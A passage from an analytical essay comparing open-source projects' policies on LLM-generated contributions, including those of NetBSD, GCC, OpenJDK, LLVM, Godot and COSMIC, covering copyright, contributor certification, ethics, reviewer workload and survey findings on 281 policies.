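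NetBSD, a Unix-like operating system, followed a month later. In NetBSD's *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024), a developer reports adding LLM output to an existing rule against "tainted" code. Under that rule, developers who want to commit code they did not write must check its licence and confirm with the author that nobody else wrote any of it and that none of it was copied. Developers cannot reliably confirm this with an LLM, so NetBSD presumes that LLM-generated code is tainted and requires written approval from the project's core team before developers commit any.

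This puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to use the code. Hackaday's *NetBSD bans AI generated code from commits* (2024) explains that code under an incompatible or proprietary licence might otherwise end up in NetBSD. Veloren, an open-source game, has borrowed the "tainted" wording, but its rule, as quoted by Open Source Says No, includes no way to get approval.

Haiku, another independent operating system, treats LLM output as a licensing problem. Its copyright policy, which Gloor quotes, refuses contributions under "ambiguous or incompatible licenses" and says this includes most LLM-produced content. The word "most" may allow output from a model trained only on code that anyone may reuse. The Linux distribution elementary OS does not allow contributions generated by LLMs and chatbots. Servo's policy, which Willison quotes, cites copyright and ethics alongside review time and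 the risk of insecure code. Servo describes the ethical problems as harms it does not want to perpetuate, "even if only indirectly".

Projects other than operating systems share these worries. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) examined 67 prominent projects and communities that had rules on generative AI. They identified seven areas of concern, one of which was provenance (where code comes from) and licensing.

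### Redox OS, Jeremy Soller's other project

Jeremy Soller, who explained COSMIC's ban, also created Redox OS, a community-developed operating system written in Rust. Redox announced a ban in March 2026, about seven months before COSMIC. *Redox OS Draws a Line* (2026) quotes the policy, which is "not open to discussion". The project immediately closes anything clearly labelled as LLM-generated, including issues, and bans people who try to evade the rule.

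The quoted Redox policy doesn't give a reason for the ban. The blogger thinks the reason may be review burden, which is also Soller's main reason for COSMIC's rule. According to the title of a Hacker News thread, Redox adopted a certificate of origin policy along with the ban, so its maintainers may also have had legal questions in mind. Soller's involvement in both projects makes a shared motive plausible, but it doesn't prove that the motive was shared or that Soller wrote the Redox rule.

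Redox also includes several COSMIC applications. Until October, COSMIC could merge disclosed LLM-generated code, which could then reach Redox in the next version of the file manager. One commenter in the Hacker News thread was certain that software Redox depends on already contained LLM-written code.

### The LLM may have copied the code

LLMs learn from existing code and sometimes reproduce passages of it without the licence or the author's name. Suppose a coding agent fixes the sorting bug in COSMIC Files with thirty lines that closely match a function in another file manager. If that function is under the permissive MIT licence, COSMIC could use it in a GPLv3 application, but only with the copyright notice that the LLM left out. If it is licensed only under version 2 of the GPL, as much of the Linux kernel is, COSMIC could not use it at all, because the two versions' terms conflict. NetBSD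 prefers permissive licences, so it has to worry about any GPL code.

People who copy code by hand usually know they are doing it, but an LLM user often does not know when the model's output copies existing code. In the United States, someone can infringe copyright without intending to, so the contributor's good faith would not necessarily protect System76.

OpenJDK, which develops the main version of Java, banned AI-generated contributions in April 2026, partly because of copyright concerns. Its interim policy states that most generative AI tools train on copyrighted and licensed content and that their output can include infringing material. Under the policy, a contributor who has an LLM write a hundred lines and edits ten of them still may not submit the result.

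The copyright risk depends on the code. There are only a few sensible ways to compare two file names, and copyright does not protect code whose form follows entirely from its function. Reproducing a long, distinctive algorithm is riskier. OpenJDK and NetBSD don't estimate how often LLMs reproduce protected code, so their bans are precautions against a risk of unknown size.

US courts have said more about training models than about using their output. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, but the authors who sued had not alleged that the models' output infringed their copyright. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022 over Copilot, a coding assistant. The ruling they appealed concerned missing copyright notices. It did not decide whether a project infringes by merging Copilot's suggestions, and no US court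 appears to have done so yet. In a July 2026 discussion among developers of GHC, the main Haskell compiler, one participant described the American case law as far from settled (quoted in Andreas, 2026).

### Nobody may own the output

Even if an LLM copies nothing, its output may have no copyright owner. In a post to the GCC mailing list (2026), Christopher Albert, a contributor to the compiler, summarised the US Copyright Office's January 2025 report. Copyright does not protect purely AI-generated material, but using AI as an aid does not by itself remove protection, which depends on how far a person controlled the final expression. A person's selection, arrangement or modification of the output may qualify. The Office also concluded that, with the tools then available, writing prompts did not give a person enough control to count as the author.

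In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a copyrighted work needs a human author, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The applicant had named a machine as the sole author of an image, so the court did not have to decide how much of an LLM's code a programmer must rewrite to become its author.

COSMIC relies on copyright to enforce the GPL. A company that wants to put COSMIC Files into a closed-source product needs permission to copy it, and the GPL gives permission only if the company also releases the product's source code. If nobody owns the copyright to a function, the company can copy that function without accepting the GPL's conditions.

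Little is lost if copyright doesn't protect a ten-line fix. Anyone who copied the whole file manager would still copy thousands of lines that people wrote, and the owners of those lines could enforce the GPL. More would be lost if an agent wrote an entire COSMIC application from a short prompt. COSMIC's shared libraries use the MPL, whose conditions apply file by file, so a single LLM-written file could be unprotected even if people wrote everything around it. Redox has less to lose, since its MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice.

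LLM-generated code can also complicate copyright registration. The owner of an American work normally has to register it before suing for infringement, and the Copyright Office expects applicants to exclude AI-generated material unless the amount is trivial. A project that never recorded which parts came from an LLM would struggle to identify what to exclude. However, a disclosure rule would solve this problem as well as a ban would, and possibly better, because it gives honest contributors a way to mark which lines an LLM generated.

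The law also varies between countries. Albert writes that copyright in the EU depends on whether a person made free and creative choices, while British law treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. The same function might therefore have a copyright owner in the UK but not in the US.

A ban cannot stop people outside the project from using LLMs to escape the GPL. Somebody used an LLM to rewrite chardet, a Python library, and the library then got a new licence. SourceHut, a code-hosting service, cites this as an example of circumventing copyleft, the GPL's requirement that people share changed versions on the same terms. The news site LWN's *Weekly Edition for March 12, 2026* (2026) expected court decisions, probably conflicting ones, on whether an LLM can "launder" source code in this way. Somebody could try the same with COSMIC Files without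 opening a pull request.

### GCC's limit of about fifteen lines

GCC's ban applies to contributions large enough for copyright to matter. Its developers had begun to receive LLM-written patches, and on 24 April 2026 its steering committee approved a group to draft a policy (GCC, 2026). The committee announced the result on 29 July. Under the *AI Policy*, GCC declines "legally significant" contributions that include LLM output or derive from it. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (lechynte, 2026) gives the threshold as roughly 15 lines, following the guidelines of the wider GNU project.

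Maintainers may accept smaller LLM-written changes if the contributor marks them, and LLM-written test cases of any length. The steering committee will review the policy by the start of 2027.

The policy gives no reason for the limit. But in April, a co-writer of an earlier draft had said on the mailing list that the legal status of AI-generated code was unclear, that such code was not copyrightable, and that it did not meet GCC's legal requirements for contributions.

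GCC's fifteen-line threshold is only a rule of thumb. In Oracle's lawsuit against Google over Java, a jury found in 2012 that Google had infringed copyright by copying a nine-line function. Still, the threshold shows what a ban based mainly on copyright can look like. GCC could accept a ten-line sorting fix written by an LLM, while COSMIC's declaration applies to contributions of any length.

Albert, who had used AI tools for a substantial part of a recent series of bug fixes, asked for a more permissive policy. Albert had reviewed, tested and signed off every patch, and argued that GCC should ask whether a person had enough control over the final result. Another participant, Pinski, replied that GCC should have rejected those patches, and described LLM output as "mixed up maybe not so legal copyrighted code".

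### Can a contributor honestly sign the DCO?

COSMIC's contributors must certify under the Developer Certificate of Origin that they have the right to submit their work. Suppose an agent writes a whole sorting function and the contributor only reads and tests it. The contributor cannot say they received it from someone who made the same certification, because an LLM cannot certify anything. They also cannot easily say that it is based on earlier work under a suitable licence, because they do not know what earlier work the LLM drew on, if any. The remaining option is to certify that they wrote at least part of it.

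On the ghc-devs mailing list (2026), GHC's developers debated a draft policy under which carefully reviewing LLM output, revising it where necessary and taking responsibility for every line amounted to human authorship. Wolfgang Jeltsch objected that if an LLM assembled the work from a person's guidelines, that person was only a reviewer. Somebody suggested adding "for the purposes of this policy", which would let GHC apply its own rule consistently but would not make anyone an author in court.

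If the contributor rewrites half the function, they can truthfully say that they wrote part of it, but they also need the right to submit the other half. If nobody owns those lines, the contributor needs no one's permission. If the LLM copied them, the contributor lacks that right and probably does not know it. Somebody who has substantially reworked an LLM's draft can therefore sign the certificate in good faith, with some risk of being wrong, while somebody who pasted it in unchanged is interpreting the certificate's wording loosely.

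OpenJDK has a stronger legal case for a ban than COSMIC would. OpenJDK contributors sign the Oracle Contributor Agreement, which requires them to own the rights in what they submit and to grant those rights to Oracle. They can't do that with code that nobody owns. The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) requires only the right to submit the code.

### Projects that accept the legal risk

Linux kernel developers still use the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), and they accept LLM-assisted code. *Linux Lays Down the Law on AI-Generated Code* (AI the News That's Fit to Prompt, 2026) explains that under the kernel's policy, an "Assisted-by" line records that a model helped, but only a person can certify the DCO, and that person is responsible for the change.

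Oracle backs two related projects with opposite policies on AI contributions. Shortly after OpenJDK announced its ban, GraalVM published a policy allowing contributors to use AI. Contributors to both projects sign the same Oracle Contributor Agreement, according to InfoQ's *Oracle's OpenJDK Bans Generative AI Contributions While Oracle's GraalVM Allows Them* (2026). GraalVM makes the person who submits a change responsible for all of it. Its maintainers may ask about the code's origin and licensing, and may reject a change that its contributor cannot explain, defend or maintain.

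Open Source For You quotes Sai Rahul Poruri, who heads FOSS United, as believing that intellectual property is the real reason for OpenJDK's ban. That may be right, but the agreement alone can't explain why GraalVM decided differently. OpenJDK also cites safety, because governments and businesses run critical systems on Java, and it may be willing to take less risk than GraalVM. Oracle is still working on a permanent policy for OpenJDK.

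OpenSSL, whose encryption library secures much of the internet's traffic, instead requires people who use AI for a non-trivial part of their contributions to sign an updated licence agreement with clauses about AI. They must also declare the use with each contribution. In the GHC discussion, Andreas thought it would probably be enough to add one line making contributors responsible for ensuring that generated code is compatible with the compiler's licence.

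A signature identifies whom to ask about a complaint, but it doesn't make copied code lawful or give unowned code an owner. The better argument for projects that allow LLM-generated code is that they have always accepted code whose origins they could not check. The kernel's maintainers have decided to accept somewhat more of that risk, even though its GPL depends on copyright as much as COSMIC's does. System76 could reasonably do the same, or decide that outside code is not worth the extra risk to a company that sells computers.

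### Consent, energy and craft

SourceHut makes the ethical case at length in the August 2026 announcement of its new terms. It acknowledges practical problems but writes that its reasons are "more about politics and ethics than anything else". It objects that AI companies have taken open-source software for training "by force and without regard for the wishes of the software authors". SourceHut says these companies disregard the licences and then charge rent for models that give little back.

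SourceHut's biggest concern is the climate. It calls LLMs "an extremely energy-inefficient way of solving the problems they address" and argues that because software engineers have influence over the institutions that deploy LLMs, they have a duty to resist them. It also objects to the low pay and inhumane conditions of people who help train models. SourceHut concedes that LLMs find real bugs and that many programmers report good results with them, but it does not think the benefits of AI-written software outweigh these harms.

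AerynOS, a Linux distribution still in early development, gives similar reasons. Its maintainers object to how companies gather training data and also cite environmental, quality and legal concerns, according to Linuxiac's *AerynOS Blocks LLM Use, Citing Ethical Training Data and Environmental Costs*.

Other people want to protect programming as a craft. Holwerda (2026) calls programming "a form of artistic expression", comparable to writing or painting, in *Codeberg's programmer user base overwhelmingly votes to ban slopcoded projects*. Fyrox, a game engine on Open Source Says No's list, describes itself as "handcrafted" and says it has no place for AI-generated code. A participant on the Haskell mailing list objected that GHC's long draft of dos and don'ts avoided the psychological effects of LLMs and the developers' values. The participant would now support only a blanket ban, as the best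 way to "regain control, take a breath and continue the journey with caution", but accepted that a ban might not be good for GHC.

People who hold these views can see compromise itself as a moral failure. When the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, published advice both for contributors who reject LLMs and for those who use them, one reply complained that taking "both sides" meant giving in.

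These objections do not by themselves justify a rule like COSMIC's. By the time somebody opens a pull request, the model has already used the electricity, so refusing the code saves energy only if it discourages future LLM use. If training and running the models cause the harm, asking an LLM to find a bug also contributes to it. Yet OpenJDK allows contributors to use AI privately to understand, debug and review code, and SourceHut discourages private use without forbidding it. The maintainers of stb, a set of C libraries, are more consistent because they refuse code and bug reports that anyone has even analysed with AI.

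Ethical aims can also conflict. Libreboot, a project that provides free firmware to start a computer before its operating system loads, dropped its total ban in November 2026. According to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026), its founder, Lhehaa Rhoeow, considered the ban unrealistic because Libreboot builds on coreboot, which accepts AI-assisted work. Libreboot still tries to reduce the amount of AI-generated code, and recently gave up a battery-charging feature for ThinkPad laptops to avoid an AI-generated fix. But Rhoeow considers it more important to free users from proprietary code, and so plans to use new coreboot code that may replace some of Intel's proprietary firmware, despite suspecting that AI helped to write it. System76 faces a similar problem because many of its laptops ship with firmware based on coreboot.

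### Codeberg's vote and SourceHut's terms

Two code-hosting services adopted rules based on such objections in the summer of 2026. In July, members of Codeberg, a nonprofit alternative to GitHub, voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to restrict AI-generated projects.

Codeberg's clause covers only projects that "mostly consist" of AI-written code, according to a reader's comment that quotes it under Holwerda's article, although Holwerda calls it a complete ban. A programmer who uses an LLM for part of a project can still host it on Codeberg, so the 71 percent of voting members who supported the clause do not necessarily oppose every use of LLMs in programming. The clause gives two reasons for excluding mostly AI-written projects: their copyright status is unclear, and they have few safeguards against harmful code. It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly* adds practical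 motives, including the load that AI companies' web crawlers put on servers and the rising cost of hardware.

SourceHut's terms go further and prohibit, for new projects from 10 September, both "original content" written with LLMs and software that facilitates the use of generative AI. Users can keep copies of outside projects such as the Linux kernel because these are not "original". SourceHut will consider exceptions case by case, and existing projects with AI-assisted code can stay if they change their practice.

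Both services restrict what people may host, while COSMIC restricts what they may submit in a pull request. A Codeberg project could merge an LLM-written fix every week without breaking Codeberg's rule, as long as people wrote most of the project's code. Neither service's rules bind COSMIC, which System76 hosts on GitHub.

### How far System76 relies on these arguments

Copyright came up at COSMIC before the ban, in the August remark about rejected pull requests. But in October Soller gave review work as the main reason, and Linuxiac wrote that System76 did not mean the policy as opposition to AI tools in general. OpenNET mentions neither copyright nor ethics in its account of the company's reasons. Copyright may still have played a part, since Soller did not say review work was the only reason.

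The exception for cosmic-flatpak makes an ethical motive unlikely. A company that objected to how LLMs are trained, or to the energy they use, would have little reason to offer LLM-written applets in its app catalogue. The exception fits a copyright motive somewhat better, because the applets' code stays out of COSMIC's repositories and cannot weaken its licences. But System76 still helps distribute the applets, and its sandbox checks would not reveal whether an LLM had copied somebody's code.

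## The case for accepting LLM-assisted work that a person answers for

Until October, COSMIC accepted LLM-generated code if the contributor disclosed it and understood it. Most projects with a written AI policy still accept it on similar terms, as Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli found in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026). Many of these projects' maintainers also complain about AI slop, but they think a project should judge the patch and the person who sends it, and leave the choice of tool to that person.

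### Someone has to answer for the code

If the sorting fix fails on Vietnamese file names, a maintainer wants someone to explain why the code works as it does and to repair it. An LLM can't take on either duty. On the accountability view, the project should hold the contributor to both, whether they typed the fix, adapted it from a forum answer or had an agent write it. The policy of Mastodon, a social network program, makes the human contributor "the sole party responsible for the contribution". Yang and colleagues report that CloudNativePG, which develops software for running databases, uses the same sentence and adds that "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer.

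The weak point of this case is that contributors may not understand the code they promise to answer for, because people tend to learn less from reading code than from writing it. On the mailing list of GHC, the Haskell compiler, Josh Meredith compared a contributor who has reviewed an LLM's patch to a student who has watched the lectures and feels ready for the exam. Linebender, which accepts LLM-written code, has found that people overestimate how well they understand the code when they left most of the decisions to the agent. In the discussion of *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* (2025), a draft for the LLVM compiler project, one developer admitted using AI out of laziness, for unfamiliar jobs and for large rewrites, and thought each of these made it harder to review the result properly.

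A contributor can also accept full responsibility and then stop answering messages, and System76 can then only close the pull request or refuse the next one. The same is true of a stranger who wrote every line by hand, so this is a reason to be careful with strangers but not much of a reason to ask which tool they used.

### Good patches and honest contributors

A ban also turns away work that a project would have wanted. Linebender says it has no ban because LLM agents can produce high-quality code. One example in the LLVM draft is a patch that arrives with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves a program's meaning. A reviewer with that proof has much less need to know who or what wrote the patch. Desktop code rarely comes with proofs, but a maintainer can run a test that fails before the sorting fix and passes after it, which is weaker evidence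 of the same kind.

Some of the lost work would come from people who would not start contributing without an LLM. In July 2026 a participant named Tom told GHC's developers that contributing to the compiler seemed possible only with LLMs, because Tom lacked the stamina to stay engaged without them. A policy that discouraged LLMs would make Tom less likely to contribute. A maintainer could see Tom's comment as an offer of help or as a warning, because maintaining merged code also takes stamina.

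COSMIC may lose little useful work from newcomers if Soller is right that maintainers rarely accepted their LLM-written submissions. It could lose more from experienced contributors, whom the ban also covers.

The ban can also put honest contributors at a disadvantage. Suppose two newcomers each have an agent write the same ten-line fix. One reads COSMIC's template, admits using the agent and sees the pull request closed. The other makes the template's declaration anyway and, unless a maintainer notices, gets a review and perhaps a merge. Deno, a program for running JavaScript, encourages disclosure instead. Under its policy, which Hora and colleagues quote, contributors face no penalty for using AI, but maintainers reject a pull request if they suspect the contributor of hiding it.

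Disclosure can harm honest people too. Moritz Angermann, a GHC contributor, uses a code editor with the Copilot assistant and so cannot rule out that an LLM contributed to any given patch. Under GHC's draft policy, Angermann would disclose possible LLM use every time to be safe, and would expect other developers to see Angermann as a second-class contributor. Angermann also distrusted vague rules that nobody can enforce, because people can easily use them against others.

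Meredith accepted that some people would lie, but suggested that a strict policy might deter the likely liars, at least those mainly after easy praise. Meredith also thought it unreasonable to equate glimpsing an LLM's summary in a web search with deliberately asking one for code. COSMIC's declaration covers only generated content that ends up in the pull request, so it doesn't rule out seeing such a summary. Angermann's editor would still be a problem, since a line it completes counts as generated content.

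### Is it discrimination to exclude a way of working?

Simon Peyton Jones, one of Haskell's designers, posted GHC's draft policy on 10 July 2026. It permitted LLM-assisted contributions but stated a strong preference for human-written ones. Angermann objected that this "segregates" developers. Magnus Viernickel replied that the word was unacceptable, because asking people to disclose LLM use does not dehumanise anybody.

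Angermann spent much of the next day reading about the term, then made the more careful claim that the draft "stratifies" contributions and so gives people who use LLMs a lower social status. Some reviewers had said they would not look at labelled patches, and GHC merges nothing without a review, so the lower status could exclude these people in practice. Later in the debate, Angermann called this discrimination and listed workflow alongside gender, religion and disability.

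Meredith answered that "LLM user" is not an innate trait or a socioeconomic status, and hardly existed as a category until recently. People who use LLMs can still program as they did before. A ban is therefore a judgement about software rather than the contributor. Meredith also rejected the comparison with glasses or a screen reader, calling LLMs "more like a weird IDE" (an IDE is a program for writing code). GHC could also lift a ban later, Meredith pointed out.

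The ban does not seem to discriminate against most contributors. Projects already dictate the programming language, formatting and tests, and few people would call that discrimination. This comparison is less convincing for a programmer whose injured hands make long typing painful, and who could describe a change to an agent and check what it wrote. An LLM would help that person work around a physical limitation, much as glasses do. The reported wording of COSMIC's declaration makes no exception for such programmers.

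Angermann preferred a plain ban to a ranking. A project that uses a ranking invites people who use LLMs to contribute and then holds them in lower regard, whereas a ban sends them elsewhere. This objection therefore applies more to a project that tolerates LLM use while disapproving of it than to COSMIC since October. Angermann proposed permitting LLMs, applying the same contribution rules whatever the tool, and treating disclosure as context for the reviewer that has no bearing on quality.

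On 28 July Moritz Angermann published a compromise with Julian Ospald, who had called for a complete ban. In *A shared statement on our environment in the face of LLMs* (2026), they agree that GHC should judge contributions on their merits, and that people must label LLM-generated content or risk rejection. They also consider some uses inappropriate, such as feeding somebody's email to an LLM to generate an answer, or sending a large patch that takes longer to review than to create.

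Another developer, Teo Camarasu, welcomed the statement as a resolution of their disagreement but opposed adopting it in place of a policy. Camarasu pointed out that under GHC's existing guidance, people should submit only what they could have created without AI. This test is unusual because it concerns the contributor's ability rather than who typed the code. Angermann agreed with it but doubted that anyone could tell whether a contributor met it.

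### Rules that allow LLMs

The standard Rust compiler uses LLVM, a collection of compiler tools, to produce machine code, so COSMIC's own programs are compiled with software whose maintainers accept LLM-assisted patches. LLVM adopted its policy at the start of 2026, according to It's FOSS, and the draft from late 2025 explains the reasoning at length.

Under the draft, the contributor is always the author and must review, test and understand everything they submit. Newcomers should keep their first contributions below 150 added lines, not counting tests, until maintainers have reason to trust them. Reid Kleckner, who wrote the draft, called the figure "completely arbitrary". The draft encourages but does not require contributors to say when a tool generated a significant part of their work. They may use AI to translate their thoughts into English. Reviewers may also use AI, but a person must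 decide whether to accept the change.

The draft also gives maintainers a quick way to turn down contributions that are worth less to LLVM than the time it takes to review them. Kleckner calls these contributions "extractive", a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. A maintainer who thinks a pull request is extractive pastes in a standard reply, adds a label and stops engaging unless the contributor shrinks the change or makes a better case for it. System76 could have used a similar procedure to reject unwanted features in a few minutes, whatever tool the contributor used.

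Some LLVM developers saw problems with the label. One argued that applying it amounts to an accusation, which less secure reviewers would hesitate to make. In their example, two maintainers label a poor patch and stop reviewing it, and the only reviewer left is the contributor's colleague, who approves it. The same developer wanted a blanket ban, partly because a simple rule is easier to apply. Another proposed discouraging only newcomers from generating code with AI, since established contributors can judge the output. Kleckner was open to that. This proposal fits System76's complaint more closely than the rest of the draft does, because System76's trouble came from first-time contributors using LLMs.

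web-platform-tests is a collection of tests that browser makers share to check whether their browsers follow web standards. web-platform-tests' *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* concentrates on conversation. One person must open each pull request, write its description, understand every proposed change and be ready to discuss it. Authors may use LLMs for the code, and the project encourages them to explain significant use in the commit message. LLM text does not belong in the main body of a description or reply. Anyone who wants to include some has to label it and fold it into a section that readers must click to open, or put it in a quotation block if it is no longer than a paragraph. Reviewers can then skip it. The project may ban people who repeatedly break these rules.

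For System76, this would have dealt with fluent but empty replies if people had complied, but it would have done little about unplanned features. A test suite has less need for a rule about unplanned features, since web standards largely determine what people should test.

Linebender develops graphics and interface libraries in Rust, so its reviewers read similar code to COSMIC's. Its contributors must disclose LLM use before a reviewer asks, even if they have checked every line. The disclosure goes in the pull request description so it becomes part of the project's permanent history. Contributors must also disclose when an LLM proposed the outline or architecture of code they wrote themselves, which COSMIC's declaration does not cover.

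Linebender has a practical rule for autocompletion. Contributors don't need to disclose single lines or small blocks of routine code. Most Rust statements end with a semicolon, so contributors should treat any suggestion with more than one semicolon as LLM code. They also don't need to disclose using an LLM to debug, explore the code or check spelling.

Linebender still requires effort from contributors. It refuses bots and pull requests that an LLM generated from end to end, and it expects contributors to review their own LLM-assisted work as carefully as they would another person's. These rules would have excluded much of what System76 seems to have been receiving. But they depend on the contributor's honesty about as much as the ban does, and a maintainer may have to ask several questions to find out how much of a patch the contributor shaped.

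### Limits on newcomers

A project can also restrict what new contributors may submit, whatever tools they use. Godot's maintainers write that they were short of qualified reviewers long before LLMs, but that AI-generated contributions made the problem impossible to keep ignoring. Under a rule they announced in 2026, anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs explicit permission before submitting a new feature or a significant restructuring of existing code. Newcomers can still fix bugs and improve the documentation, which gives them time to learn the code and gives maintainers time to get to know them.

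Godot announced strict AI rules alongside this limit, so it is not a permissive project. It bars autonomous agents and substantial AI-written code. It allows AI only for menial jobs such as completing code or finding and replacing text, and contributors must disclose even those uses. What counts as "substantial" depends on factors such as complexity and the contributor's experience, but Godot presumes that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial.

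Other projects limit how many pull requests a person can have open at once. Kilo Code, a coding agent, asks people, especially new contributors, to keep no more than three open. Jaeger, a tool for monitoring software, also sets a limit for newcomers and puts any pull requests above it on hold or closes them. Mypy, which checks Python code for errors, closes pull requests from new contributors if they are mostly LLM output with little human input.

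A few projects have stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders. PocketBase, a database program, temporarily restricted pull requests to existing collaborators because of LLM spam. Outsiders can instead open an issue and link to their own copy of the code. The drawing tool tldraw will keep automatically closing all outside pull requests until GitHub provides better ways of managing them.

A less formal approach is to limit the attention each newcomer gets. ezyang, who has spent years guiding outside patches into PyTorch, a machine-learning library, describes it in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*. Each newcomer gets one chance at a maintainer's attention and must then do something that takes more effort to show they are worth the time. If a patch is basically good, the maintainer takes it over, has a coding agent make the remaining corrections, and merges it. Otherwise, the maintainer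 closes it with a brief explanation or sends it back to the contributor. This would avoid most of the waiting and explaining that wears reviewers down. However, COSMIC's current wording does not allow maintainers to use a coding agent this way, because the reported declaration has no exemption for staff.

The table compares how these rules would handle two honest newcomers to COSMIC. One sends an 800-line file-tagging feature that nobody requested and that an agent wrote entirely. The other sends a ten-line bug fix that they wrote with an LLM, have tested and understand. The answers are interpretations of the rules.

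| Rule | Unrequested 800-line feature | Ten-line fix |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM's draft | A maintainer can label it extractive and stop reading. | Goes to review |
| web-platform-tests | Goes to review if the newcomer understands it and wrote the description | Goes to review |
| Linebender | Barred, because an agent did all the work | Goes to review with disclosure |
| Godot | Barred without permission, and barred as substantial AI-written code | Probably goes to review with disclosure |
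| PocketBase | The newcomer can only link to it. | The newcomer can only link to it. |
| COSMIC since October | Barred | Barred |

Godot's permission rule best fits the problem System76 described, which was unplanned work from first-time contributors. It would stop a newcomer's unplanned feature even if they lied about using an LLM, because maintainers can check how many merged pull requests a contributor has. The Pop!_OS guide already advised contributors to discuss large features first, and COSMIC could have made that compulsory. The rule would not have stopped many small LLM-written bug fixes from arriving at once, and a contributor might get past it with four merged typo corrections.

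### What 281 policies allow

Hora and colleagues started with the 2,000 most-starred GitHub repositories that had at least 100 commits and some activity in 2026. They searched dedicated AI policy files, contribution guides and the instruction files that coding agents read, and found policies in 245 repositories. They then added policies from 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel, OpenJDK and Zig, for a total of 281. The three researchers divided the classification between them. Two of them independently classified a sample of 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 judgements, or 90 percent.

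Of the 281 policies, 214 permit AI in code contributions and another 20 encourage it, for a total of 83.3 percent. Forty-two, or 14.9 percent, forbid it. Only 15 forbid AI in every kind of contribution. Permission usually comes with conditions. 67.3 percent of the policies require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and explaining the change, and 43.4 percent make the contributor accountable for it.

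Of the policies, 48.8 percent require contributors to disclose LLM use, 4.6 percent explicitly do not require it, and the rest give no guidance. Policies that specify where to disclose it usually name the pull request description. Some projects want a line in the commit message that names the tool, whereas Requests, a Python library, makes contributors remove any line that credits an LLM as co-author.

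Projects are much less willing to accept LLM-written conversation. Among the 281 policies, 27.8 percent forbid AI in comments and discussions and 13.9 percent permit it. For bug and security reports, 14.6 percent forbid it and 15.7 percent permit it. COSMIC's objection to generated descriptions is therefore fairly ordinary, but its ban on generated code puts it in a small minority.

The researchers also counted 188 measures against AI slop, of ten kinds:

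| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close pull requests with little or no review | 91 | 48.4% |
| Ban or block users | 39 | 20.8% |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | 4.8% |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 | 3.2% |
| Add instructions for agents | 4 | 2.1% |
| Label pull requests | 4 | 2.1% |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
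| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
| Denounce users publicly | 3 | 1.6% |

Rules like Godot's are rare in this list, even though demands on reviewers' time are a common complaint. Most projects allow LLM-assisted submissions and close bad ones quickly.

In an earlier study, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (May 2026), Hora and Robbes examined 1,000 popular repositories and 118 policies. They found that 78 percent of the policies allowed AI-assisted contributions and 22 percent discouraged them. They also found that 51 percent required disclosure and 74 percent required a human in the loop.

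The rise from 78 to 83.3 percent is weak evidence that projects are not becoming more restrictive, although the later paper cites it as a sign of this. The later sample includes agents' instruction files, which are more common in projects that already use agents. The categories also changed. The first study put 51 percent of policies under "welcome", while the second put only 7.1 percent under "encourage". The earlier "discouraged" group included Mastodon, which says it does not generally encourage AI-assisted work, a weaker position than a ban.

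Policies also change quickly. Of 92 dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, 84 dated from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half. Most of the revisions with a stated reason tightened quality checks, clarified disclosure or stressed human responsibility. Two reserved easy, well-explained issues for people working without AI, presumably so that beginners could still learn from them. NetBox removed a ban on AI-generated pull requests, the game engine Bevy has also abandoned a ban, and KDE, which makes another Linux desktop, has drafted guidelines. In August 2026, developers of Debian, the distribution that Ubuntu and therefore Pop!_OS build on, voted to reject a ban and leave disclosure voluntary, according to Help Net Security.

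Meilisearch may have moved the other way. In August its main repository still required disclosure, according to Hora and colleagues, but by November Open Source Says No listed the project as banning AI-generated content from outsiders. Meilisearch may have tightened its rule at about the same time as COSMIC, or it may have had two conflicting documents.

The 83.3 percent is a share of written policies from popular or well-known projects, and smaller projects may differ. The researchers found no policy in almost 88 percent of the 2,000 repositories. They did not search pull request templates, where COSMIC put its ban, so they could have missed similar rules in other projects.

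More importantly, a project's policy can differ from what its maintainers do. COSMIC's disclosure rule would have counted as permission before October, but by August the project was reportedly rejecting most large LLM-written pull requests. Other projects in the 83.3 percent may do the same.

### Where COSMIC fits

Yang and colleagues studied why projects choose such different rules. They read the public policies and related discussions of 67 projects and communities as of February 2026, and sorted them by how each understood the problem. Fourteen were prohibitionist. They saw a risk in LLM output, often its uncertain origin, that ordinary review could not remove. Forty set boundaries and demanded accountability, which usually meant allowing AI under special rules about disclosure, testing or responsibility. The remaining 13 put quality first and applied their usual standards whatever tools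 contributors used. One of these is Oh My Zsh, a set of add-ons for the command line, whose maintainers are "not interested in policing tooling".

These numbers do not show how common each approach is, because the researchers looked for projects with AI rules and followed links from one to the next. The groups also overlap, since 23 of the 67 projects mixed two approaches. Even among the 40 that set boundaries, 43 percent refused some AI-generated material outright, such as unverified security reports.

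Before October, COSMIC belonged with those 40. Its rule is now prohibitionist, but Soller's main reason for it, the work of review, is not typical of prohibitionist projects. NetBSD, for example, bans LLM output because reviewers cannot tell where it came from, no matter how long they look. Soller's complaint is closer to the concerns of Oh My Zsh, whose maintainers call review the bottleneck.

Yang and colleagues argue that projects which treat a shortage of review time as an AI problem create new barriers when general controls would be enough. To reduce the load on reviewers, they suggest requiring an agreed issue before a pull request, asking for evidence that the change works, or limiting how many pull requests a person may have open. They reserve outright bans mainly for cases where the code's origin is in doubt, and advise projects to tighten their rules gradually.

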